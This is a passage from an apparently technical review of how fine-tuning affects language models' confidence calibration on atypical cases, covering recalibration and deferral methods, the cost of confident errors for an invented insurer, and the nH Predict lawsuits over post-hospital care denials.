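The questions about alcohol and seat belts have almost the same ECE, yet a person must read 5% of the flags for one and 64% for the other. The ECEs are similar because nearly all narratives are clear negatives on both questions, and these dominate the average. Pooling all 16 questions hides even more, since a person would then have to read only 0.8% of the flags.

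Pooled over all questions, Jev's probabilities were, if anything, too close to the middle, and they were too high on average (4.8%, when the true rate was 2.7%). On seat-belt flags, however, Jev was overconfident by at least 21 points, because every flag had a probability above 50% and only 29% of these were right. By the same reasoning, it was overconfident by at least 17 points on flags for intentional acts. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since pregnancy was equally rare and all of the pregnancy flags were right. Each of these three questions had only four or five positive examples among the human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

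Jev's probabilities are too high partly because of rounding. Jev reports probabilities to two decimals and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers, so none was below 1%. If an event occurs in 0.4% of narratives, its average probability must therefore be at least 0.6 percentage points too high. A correction with two fitted parameters reduced the pooled ECE from 0.023 to 0.007 on narratives not used to fit it.

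A review budget based on flags also leaves out the cases the model fails to flag. The budget for vehicle defects is zero because 96% of the flags were right, but Jev flagged only 54% of the narratives that described a defect. An insurer that reviewed only flagged claims would likewise miss any unusual claim that the model classified as ordinary.

The study also shows how far official records can differ from what an officer described. Nine of the questions have a matching field in the Texas crash database. Rafe and Das measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On drug involvement, Jev's kappa was 0.96 against the human labels but 0.48 against the database, largely because officers mention facts in the narrative that they don't enter in the field. A model fine-tuned on the database could learn to leave out the same facts. ECE did little to reveal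 the problem, because it was typically about the same against either set of labels.

### Past decisions in a prompt

An organisation can also use its past decisions without training a model on them, by showing the model a few similar cases along with the new one. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how wrong decisions in such cases affect the model. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Apple's warranty and Airbnb's refund rules, and wrote 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then showed the model three near-copies of each request, each with a recorded decision.

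In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six attempts when given no past cases, in none of six when given three near-copies marked as denied, and in all six when the same three were marked as approved. If confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers, the three past cases raised it from the lowest possible level to the highest, whichever way they were marked.

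Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approvals by 39.1 percentage points across all 65 requests. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced a similar effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear tendency to do so.

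But correct past cases could mislead these stronger models too. When a keyword search supplied similar cases with the intended decisions, agreement with human judges was about 20 points lower for Opus and 15 points lower for Sol than when no cases were shown. A likely reason is contrast, since having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to having no water at all. All six Claude and GPT models gave fewer approvals after seeing unlabelled cases that clearly deserved approval than after seeing ones that clearly deserved denial.

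Recorded decisions had more influence when the cases were similar to the request. The effect on DeepSeek was only 6.3 points, and could have been chance, when the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. It was 25.1 points when they were the closest cases a search could find after the request's own near-copies were removed. The rainwater claim has no near-copies, so a search might return ordinary water-damage claims, all of them rejected. Those could push a model towards "reject" even though none involved an accessory from the dealer.

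After fine-tuning, by contrast, a wrong decision in the records can affect the model's answers even when that case is not in the prompt. An office can delete a bad example from a prompt immediately, but it usually has to retrain a fine-tuned model to remove the example's influence. Yao and colleagues did not fine-tune any model, so their experiment cannot show whether prompting or fine-tuning makes a model copy mistakes more often. They also chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, and the effects may be smaller on clear cases.

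### How little evidence comes from live use

In these six studies, only Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on an organisation's records. They had not yet put it into use and did not measure its confidence. Coots and colleagues studied loans from an automated system in live use, but had to reconstruct its risk model, and the reconstruction was not a language model. None of the six studies measured the calibration of a fine-tuned language model that was making or proposing real decisions.

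Live use would also create a new form of the selective labels problem. If claims skip review when the model's confidence is above 0.9, adjusters see only the less confident decisions, and the office learns about confident errors only when a customer complains. Checking a random sample of the unreviewed claims would reveal some of these errors, but if 2% of those claims are atypical, a sample of 500 would contain only about ten atypical claims.

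## Trials of methods for restoring calibration

Most methods for restoring calibration need labelled cases, and few organisations have many atypical cases with labels. Some methods correct a model's confidence after training, and others change the training itself. Deferral leaves the model unchanged and passes low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on a second dataset, and only occasionally on the atypical cases within one caseload.

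### Why one temperature cannot suit every case

Temperature scaling divides the score $f_i$ of every option by the same positive number $\tau$, the temperature:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 lowers the confidence of every answer, and one below 1 raises it. The option with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. An organisation chooses $\tau$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss on held-out cases with known answers.

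After fine-tuning, the invented insurer's model was right on 96% of typical claims, with 96% confidence, and on 60% of atypical claims, with 93% confidence. In this example, the model can only answer "pay" or "reject". Fitting the temperature on typical claims alone gives 1, which changes nothing, because confidence on those claims is already correct. Fitting it on all 10,000 claims gives about 1.1, which lowers confidence to 94.7% on typical claims and 91.2% on atypical ones, so the model is still overconfident by 31 points on atypical claims. A temperature of 6.4 would correct confidence on atypical claims but cut it to 62% on typical ones.

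A temperature can also fail when the whole mix of cases changes. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, medicine and school science. The table compares the models' ECE without scaling, with a temperature fitted on a dataset of general instructions, and with one fitted on similar multiple-choice questions.

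| Model | No scaling | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions worked well for all four models, but the one fitted on general instructions made calibration worse for two of them. For Llama3-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, Wang and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on that collection lowered ECE on six other test sets, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 points. ECE on psychology questions was still 21.3 points after the adjustment.

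### Letting the correction depend on atypicality

Since more atypical inputs need higher temperatures, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the temperature depend on the atypicality $a(x)$ of the input. Their atypicality-aware recalibration replaces the model's probability $\hat P(y\mid x)$ for each answer $y$ with a new one:

$$\log \hat P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\phi(a(x))\,\log \hat P(y\mid x)+S_y+\text{constant},\qquad \phi(a)=c_0+c_1a+c_2a^2$$

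The factor $\phi$ is the inverse of a temperature. For the invented insurer, it should be about 1 on typical claims and 0.16 on atypical ones. The term $S_y$ raises or lowers the probability of one answer, so the method can raise the probability of rare answers when the model sets it too low. The method can therefore change the model's decision, which temperature scaling cannot do. With two possible answers, the insurer would have five numbers to fit, which takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor once the model's outputs are available.

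This method is one of the few that researchers have tested directly on unusual cases. It improved calibration across atypicality groups for image classifiers. For Alpaca-7B, it improved both calibration and accuracy in classifying film reviews, news topics and question types. On images, it did about as well as another method whose temperature function has millions of parameters.

However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues split each dataset at random into calibration and test cases, so the calibration set contained the same kinds of atypical input as the test set. An insurer cannot calibrate on a kind of claim it has never received. For a claim more atypical than any in the calibration set, the formula extends the fitted curve, so the temperature could rise or fall. The atypicality measure for language models depends on wording, so a plainly worded rainwater claim could also receive the temperature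 of an ordinary claim.

In a medical trial from the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned image classifiers to sort photographs of skin conditions into nine classes. They compared three corrections across groups of patients with lighter and darker skin. One used a single temperature, another used a separate temperature for each skin-tone group, and the third used atypicality without any information about skin tone. With the atypicality method, the lowest accuracy in any group was 0.69, while the highest with the other two methods was 0.63. The highest ECE in any group with the atypicality method was 0.072, close to the lowest with the other two, 0.062.

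The gain in accuracy must come from the term $S_y$, so the trial doesn't show how much the atypicality measure contributed. Skin tone is also only a rough substitute for atypicality, because a patient with dark skin can have a common condition with a familiar appearance.

### Calibration in many overlapping groups

Using a separate temperature for each skin-tone group worked hardly any better than using a single one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that some groups had too few calibration images. There were 1,950 images of the two lightest skin types combined, 555 of the two darkest, and 131 with no agreed skin type.

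The same difficulty affects multicalibration, a method they cite for cases where the groups are known. It requires the model to be calibrated within every group $g$ on a list, up to a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\bigl|\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p,\;x\in g)-p\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group } g \text{ and confidence } p$$

The groups may overlap. The rainwater claim belongs to the groups for water damage, electronic parts and accessories from the dealer. A typical procedure finds a group and a confidence level at which accuracy differs from confidence, adjusts the confidences there, and repeats until no large gap remains. If the model is overconfident on accessory claims in general, the correction also applies to the rainwater claim, even though the insurer has never seen another like it.

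But, like any guarantee for a named group, this needs enough labelled claims from each group. If the model is right on 60% of accessory claims, a sample of ten gives an estimate of its accuracy with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 370 claims, and more if the insurer wants to check several confidence levels separately.

### Confidence from the original model

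If fine-tuning makes a model's confidence less reliable, an organisation could take the confidence figure from the model as it was before fine-tuning. *BaseCal* tests this on assistant models. It runs the question and the assistant's answer through the base model the assistant came from, and uses the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This needs no labels and leaves the answer unchanged.

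For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031. On questions from SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia articles, it fell from 0.526 to 0.296, which is still severe miscalibration. Fitting a temperature on labelled data gave an ECE of 0.091 on SQuAD.

The method may suit an insurer less well. A base model hasn't been trained on the insurer's private rules, such as the mileage limit on clutch repairs, so it could assign low confidence to correct decisions that follow them. The method would be more useful for cases like the rainwater claim, where general knowledge about water and electronics matters more than the insurer's files. The published tests compare general assistants with their base models and don't separate typical from atypical questions.

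### Restraining confidence during training

CogCalib, Wang and colleagues' training method, restrains confidence only on examples the model already knows. It treats an example as known if the model gives the recorded answer a high enough probability. It resets this threshold regularly by checking which questions in a separate set the model answers correctly. The loss is then

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+k\,\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{cal}}$$

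where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $k$ is 1 for known examples and 0 for others, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the restraint $\mathcal L_{\text{cal}}$. One form of restraint is label smoothing, which sets a target such as 0.9 for the recorded answer instead of 1, so the model gains nothing by pushing its confidence higher. Another form is a direct penalty on confident outputs.

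CogCalib reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with little change in accuracy. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the restraint to all examples or to a random selection. The table gives ECE in points after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA.

| Training | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 23.4 |
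| CogCalib, label smoothing | 2.5 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| CogCalib, confidence penalty | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

Label smoothing lowered ECE by about 9 points on both OpenBookQA and psychology, so the difference between the two test sets stayed at about 12 points, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. It probably made the model less confident everywhere without making it more sensitive to hard questions. An office that chose between the two versions by their results on familiar cases would pick label smoothing and get the worse calibration on history and psychology.

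The confidence penalty reduced the difference in ECE between OpenBookQA and psychology to about 2 points. Part of that reduction could come from underconfidence on OpenBookQA, because ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

The comparison with temperature scaling may overstate CogCalib's advantage. The fitted temperature left an ECE of 9.9 points even on OpenBookQA, whereas Tomihari and Sato's temperatures removed about three quarters of the error on their own task. None of the test sets isolates rare cases, but CogCalib might still help with a rare claim that has only one record, because once the model has learned the recorded answer, the claim counts as known and the restraint applies.

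### Anchoring a model to its earlier self

Another approach uses a model's own predictions from early in training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked three models on validation data and found that ECE was lowest early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. This fits the cross-entropy argument about familiar cases, although the researchers did not track atypical cases separately.

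Their method first trains the model until its ECE is lowest and saves that version. It then trains the model further with two penalties added to the usual loss. The first is a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the saved version's probabilities. Unlike Li and Wagle's drift penalty, it constrains how the model divides its probability among the options.

The second penalty uses the saved version's internal features. For each answer, the researchers average the features of the training examples with that answer, giving more weight to examples the saved version was more confident about. An example gets a confident target if its features are close to one answer's average, and an uncertain target if they fall between two averages.

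After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, Llama3-8B had these results:

| Test set | ECE in points: ordinary, anchored | Accuracy: ordinary, anchored |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 6.5, 1.7 | 92.8%, 92.7% |
| SciQ | 6.7, 2.5 | 92.4%, 92.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3, 9.3 | 79.8%, 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4, 12.5 | 72.1%, 73.1% |

Anchoring roughly halved the calibration error on the two harder unfamiliar sets and reduced the difference between them and ARC-Easy. This is better evidence that anchoring helps on unfamiliar cases than an equal reduction on every set would be. But an ECE of 12.5 points is still too high for an office that relies on a fixed confidence threshold. The choice of anchor also mattered. When a model was trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 3.6 points with an early anchor and 9.7 with a late one.

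An early anchor could slow the model's learning of rare cases, an effect that these tests don't measure. The anchor pulls the model towards the predictions of an early version, which may not yet have learned the exceptions. BERT, for example, had not learned them when its average accuracy levelled off.

### Choosing the loss by its effect on entropy

CALM, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, tries to build a correction like temperature scaling into the model so that it works across datasets. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and its own shift in score. If $\alpha$ stands for all these adjustments and $\theta$ for the model's weights, training solves two linked problems:

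$$\max_{\alpha}\;H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta(\alpha)=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\alpha)$$

The inner problem fits the weights to the training answers under the current adjustments. The outer problem changes the adjustments to raise the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ of the model's predictions $f$ on held-out inputs. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many options, so raising it counters overconfidence, and this doesn't require correct answers for the held-out inputs. The inner problem keeps the model from becoming uncertain about everything. Solving both problems exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients.

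The four models in the temperature table were trained on general instructions and tested on the same multiple-choice questions. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama-3.1, from 0.058 to 0.038 for Vicuna, from 0.112 to 0.088 for OLMo 2, and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, while the accuracy of the other three changed by at most 2.4 points. An office would be unlikely to accept eight more wrong decisions in every hundred in exchange for better calibration. The results for Llama-3.1 and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs.

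When the models were trained on one set of questions and answered another in their own words, mean calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.067. Both tests compare CALM only with the assistant model before any further training, so they don't show how much CALM improves on ordinary fine-tuning.

Jin and colleagues also tested the calibration-aware fine-tuning proposed by Xiao and colleagues. It had worked well after training on multiple-choice questions, but after training on general instructions it left ECE between 0.171 and 0.204 and made Vicuna and OLMo 2 worse calibrated than before. Even CALM did worse than temperature scaling when suitable labelled questions were available. After training on similar multiple-choice questions, CALM's ECE for Llama-3.1 was 0.175, compared with 0.022 for a single temperature fitted on such questions.

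### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained models to state their confidence more accurately, whereas the methods above change output probabilities. They asked the model each training question several times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to give its most common answer and state that accuracy as its confidence. If the model gave the same answer nine times in ten, and such answers were right 60% of the time, the target confidence was about 0.6.

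The lookup step lowered ECE on new questions from the training collections. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to report the raw agreement instead, ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with between 0.04 and 0.08 with the lookup.

In a second task, the model saw two questions and had to choose which one it was more likely to answer correctly. The table compares GPT-4.1-mini before training, after training on stated confidence alone, and after training on both tasks. All training used general academic questions, school mathematics and trivia.

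| Test set | ECE: before, one task, both tasks | AUROC: before, one task, both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.71, 0.75, 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.58, 0.63, 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10, 0.18, 0.13 | 0.67, 0.73, 0.76 |

Training on both tasks carried over to new subjects better than training on one. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same advantage for stated confidence, although its ability to compare questions got slightly worse. Training only on comparisons did not reliably improve stated confidence in either model. Accuracy stayed about the same after training, so the higher AUROC comes from better confidence figures rather than better answers.

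TruthfulQA, the test set most like the medical questions with a familiar wrong answer, is the exception: ECE rose under both kinds of training. One possible reason is that a model repeats a common misconception every time, so agreement between its replies wrongly suggests that it is right. But the model may also have become underconfident, because it was trained on questions that were hard for it and learned to state low confidence. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

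### Why a stable accuracy is not enough

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that comparing a model's accuracy on two kinds of case can fail completely as a way to check whether a confidence correction made for one kind still works on the other. An organisation might choose this check because it is obvious and easy to do.

In one example, a model assigns 25% confidence to half its answers and 75% to the other half. In the old domain, these figures are correct, so overall accuracy is 50%. In the new domain, the answers given 25% confidence are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% confidence are right 25% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 50%, but every confidence is off by 50 percentage points.

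A large difference in accuracy between the domains is more informative. If the correction makes mean confidence equal to accuracy in the old domain, calibration error in the new domain must be at least the difference between the change in accuracy and the change in mean confidence. For example, if accuracy drops from 90% to 70% while mean confidence drops only from 90% to 85%, the error is at least 15 points. Because this figure is only a minimum, it can show that a correction has failed but can't show that it still works.

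Afrin and Shihab then tested the idea on language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. They fitted corrections in one of eight domains, such as mathematics, summarisation or computer code, and applied them in another. One correction was Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the scores. Across 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation was only 0.09. A formal test based on the gap detected none of the failed corrections with 256 labelled cases per domain, and only 13% of them with 1,024.

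A few labels were more useful for fitting a new correction. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new domain made the Brier score worse in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling carried over from the old domain. The labels helped less than this comparison suggests, because a temperature carried over from the old domain made the score worse in only 13%. The judges' original confidences were also so poorly calibrated (ECE 0.39) that almost any correction would help. With the 16 labels, ECE was still 0.25, although test sets of 24 cases inflate that figure.

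An insurer could have adjusters decide 16 accessory claims and fit a temperature for those claims, which is far more practical than collecting a thousand. Calibrating without any labels would require assumptions. Afrin and Shihab imagine two domains with identical inputs, where the model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the inputs must give the same confidence in both, so it will be off by at least 25 points in one of them.

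Giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones is a common compromise, but it needs the old and new cases to overlap. In the judging experiment, a simple classifier could usually tell the domains apart perfectly from their text, and the weighting made no difference. The weighting may work better within a single caseload, where unusual claims share much of their wording with ordinary ones.

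### Deferral and confident errors

Suppose the invented insurer sends a claim to an adjuster whenever the model's confidence is below 85%. Before fine-tuning, the model's confidence is 89% on typical claims, which skip review, and 70% on atypical claims, which go to an adjuster. After fine-tuning, both groups skip review. Unreviewed errors fall from 950 to 580, but 200 of the 580 are on atypical claims, which had no unreviewed errors before. In this simplified example, raising the threshold to 95% would send the atypical claims back to an adjuster. With real claims, the model's confidence levels for the two groups overlap, so a higher threshold also sends many typical claims to review.

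Deferral can save a lot of money on routine work. Tang and Zheng, in their audit of 28 papers on typed decision models, describe a system in which Jev handled the cases where its confidence was high and GPT-6 handled the rest. The system scored 92.5, compared with 93.1 for GPT-6 alone, at 57% of the cost. When labelling texts for social science, similar systems matched a large language model at 27% to 56% of its cost.

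Tang and Zheng also report that confidence was much less informative on harder inputs, such as adversarial examples and questions without a reference answer. When Jev graded answers against a rubric, the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.57 to 0.70 on most sets and no better than chance on one. On a task that required choosing software tools, its wrong choices had a mean confidence of 0.778. Deferral therefore works worst on the cases that most need it. Some thresholds that worked on one set of cases also failed on new ones, depending on which stronger model received the deferred cases.

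Passing more cases to a stronger model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In the rubric study, stronger judges judged 84 cases, Jev's 12 most confident errors on each set, and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. Combining Jev with a stronger judge improved on the best single judge by at most 1.5 points. If a stronger model also repeated 96% of the insurer's 200 confident errors, it would correct about eight. Some of the 84 answers may not have been errors, because agreement among several models can also mean that the human label was debatable. A person would have to reread those cases to find out.

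A person can catch errors that the models share, but only in cases they review. An insurer could therefore send every highly atypical claim to an adjuster, whatever the model's confidence. If the insurer's measure of atypicality found all 500 atypical claims, adjusters would review a twentieth of the caseload and see all 200 confident errors on those claims. If it found only half of the atypical claims, adjusters would see about 100 of the errors. The review estimates for crash records suggest that the workload would also vary greatly by type of question.

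The closest published test is again by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who had a model list every plausible answer for a photograph instead of choosing one. They set a separate cutoff for each combination of confidence and atypicality. This raised the share of lists containing the right answer in groups where a single cutoff had fallen short, including atypical images. With one listing method, the average list shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 answers, out of 1,000 possible. With another, it grew from 4.2 to 9.1, mostly because of longer lists where confidence was low. An office could use such lists to send a claim to an adjuster whenever both "pay" and "reject" appear.

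## Losses from confident errors and the rules for regulated decisions

Whether an office should send more atypical claims to an adjuster depends on what wrong decisions cost. Suppose first that nobody at the invented insurer reviews the model's decisions. Fine-tuning then cuts errors on the 9,500 typical claims from 950 to 380 and raises errors on the 500 atypical claims from 175 to 200. If an atypical error costs $r$ times as much as a typical one, the change in total loss, measured in typical errors, is

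$$(380+200r)-(950+175r)=25r-570$$

The loss rises only if $r$ is above 22.8. If a typical error costs €300, an atypical one would have to cost more than €6,840 for the loss to rise. Few warranty claims are worth that much, so this insurer would probably save money. A hospital could easily exceed the threshold, since missing a rare but treatable cancer may do far more than 23 times the harm of misjudging a common cold.

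Under the hypothesis, accuracy on atypical claims need not fall. If atypical errors stayed at 175, the total loss would fall no matter how much each one cost. Confidence affects the loss only when the office uses it to decide which claims a person will review.

### Errors that skip review

Suppose the insurer now lets every claim skip review if the model's confidence is at least 0.9, and that confidence varies within each group. The table adds invented figures for how many claims meet this threshold. These figures are consistent with the accuracy of the whole portfolio before and after fine-tuning.

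| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claims that skip review | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors among them | 300 | 270 |
| Atypical claims that skip review | 50 | 400 |
| Errors among them | 15 | 160 |
| Claims that an adjuster reads | 3,950 | 600 |

Unreviewed errors on atypical claims rise from 15 to 160 because eight times as many of these claims, 400 in total, skip review and the model's accuracy on them falls from 70% to 60%. If accuracy had stayed at 70%, there would still be 120 errors, so higher confidence alone accounts for 105 of the 145 extra errors. An insurer that trusted the model's confidence would expect at most 40 errors in those 400 claims.

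The insurer also saves money on review. If reading a claim costs €20 and adjusters correct every error they see, fine-tuning saves €67,000 by avoiding 3,350 readings and €9,000 by avoiding 30 typical errors. These savings cover the 145 extra atypical errors only if each costs less than about €524, or 1.7 times as much as a typical error. Without review, the break-even ratio was 22.8.

In practice, adjusters miss some errors. If they catch only 80% of the errors in claims they review, the break-even point rises to about three times the cost of a typical error, because review is then less useful. The exact ratios depend on the invented costs, but an insurer can repeat the calculation with its own.

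The insurer's accounts may not show the full loss. If the model wrongly rejects the rainwater claim, the car owner pays for the new control unit, and the insurer keeps the money unless the owner appeals. A calculation that includes only the insurer's costs could count this error as a saving.

### Errors with a shared cause

The expected number of errors is 160, but the actual number could be very different. Suppose each of the 400 unreviewed atypical claims has a 40% chance of a wrong decision. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{400\times0.4\times0.6}$, or about 10, and the insurer will usually see between 140 and 180 errors. If the decisions are all right or all wrong together, there is a 60% chance of no errors and a 40% chance of 400. The expected number is still 160, but the standard deviation is 196.

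Real cases are probably somewhere in between. If $n$ claims each have an error probability $p$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, then

$$\text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

For the 400 claims, a correlation of 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 10 to 22, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 63. If each error costs €5,000, the expected loss is €800,000 whatever the correlation. An insurer that has set aside €1 million can almost certainly cover its losses if the errors are independent, but it has a 40% chance of losing €2 million if either all the errors occur or none do.

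Atypical claims can easily share a cause. If a chain of dealers fitted the same reversing camera to 400 cars, rainwater could reach all the control units in the same way. The model would read almost the same description 400 times and probably make the same decision each time. Human adjusters can also share a mistake, but they are less likely to repeat it on every claim. Suppose 20 adjusters each handle 20 of the claims, and each independently settles on one reading of the policy that has a 40% chance of being wrong. The standard deviation of the number of wrongly decided claims is then about 44.

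Shared causes also make test results less reliable. At a correlation of 0.1, 400 tested claims provide about as much information about the model's accuracy as ten independent ones. If most of the atypical claims in the test set involve the same camera, the model could appear to be right on nearly all atypical claims, or on almost none. But shared errors are easier for people to find and correct, because an adjuster who reads five of the camera claims will see the same mistake five times.

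### nH Predict and the average patient

If several companies use the same model, an error can affect patients or customers of all of them. Lawsuits against two large US health insurers concern one such shared tool, nH Predict, which is not a language model. It predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this account and nearly all the other central allegations.

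The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth based decisions like this one on other patients' past data instead of the individual's condition.

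A good prediction of the average can be a bad rule for individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that patients like Lokken need 17 days of care on average, with a standard deviation of six days and a bell-shaped distribution. A prediction of 17 days is correct for the group, but an insurer that stopped paying then would cut off half the patients too early, including about one in six who need more than 23 days. The harm would come from using the prediction as a limit, even if it were perfectly calibrated. A patient with a rare complication is at even greater risk if the tool's inputs don't include the complication, because the tool will compare that patient with people who recovered normally.

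The plaintiffs also allege that managers had a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who deviated from the predictions faced discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denies both allegations. If the target applied to each patient, it would leave almost no room for individual needs, since 1% of a 17-day prediction is about four hours. If it applied only to the average over many patients, long and short stays could still balance out.

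### The 90% figure

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this figure on their belief that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. The figure has a selective labels problem, because nobody checks the denials that patients accept. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong decisions among all denials could be much lower.

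Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the publicly funded private insurance for older Americans at issue in the lawsuit, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. Because most denials were never appealed, the share that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%, even if every appeal was decided correctly. These figures cover all insurers and all kinds of care, so they don't measure nH Predict's accuracy.

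The plaintiffs also state in their complaint that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they took that number from a report on a different kind of insurance, the marketplace plans created by the Affordable Care Act. The much higher rate of 12% weakens their claim that almost nobody appeals, although most patients still don't.

### What the court has decided

In the two sides' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), UnitedHealth says that physicians made the decisions to deny coverage. Soon after the plaintiffs sued in November 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each member's plan.

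In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. The remaining two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The court therefore doesn't have to determine how accurate nH Predict is. The plaintiffs could lose even if its predictions were poor for unusual patients, as long as physicians really made the decisions.

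In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers aimed to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. But the company can withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines. Without the data, the plaintiffs will struggle to measure how well the predictions performed for different kinds of patient.

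The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and the services of its developer, naviHealth. The increase is consistent with the allegations but doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong. The order doesn't settle whether nH Predict decided claims at all.

In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. It set December 2027 as the target for the case to be ready for trial. On 1 September, the court extended one of the plaintiffs' deadlines and told both sides to propose new dates for others, so the trial could come later (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota,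 2026). It also allowed UnitedHealth Group to add the defence requested in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a regulator has approved. As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class or ruled on the remaining claims.

In *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed in a Kentucky case, five Humana members make similar allegations about nH Predict. If both insurers relied on the tool and it underestimated the needs of some unusual group, patients in that group would have lost care for the same reason at either insurer, even if they switched from one to the other.

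Medicare's rules distinguish between an individual patient and an average. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity from the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare said in guidance that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

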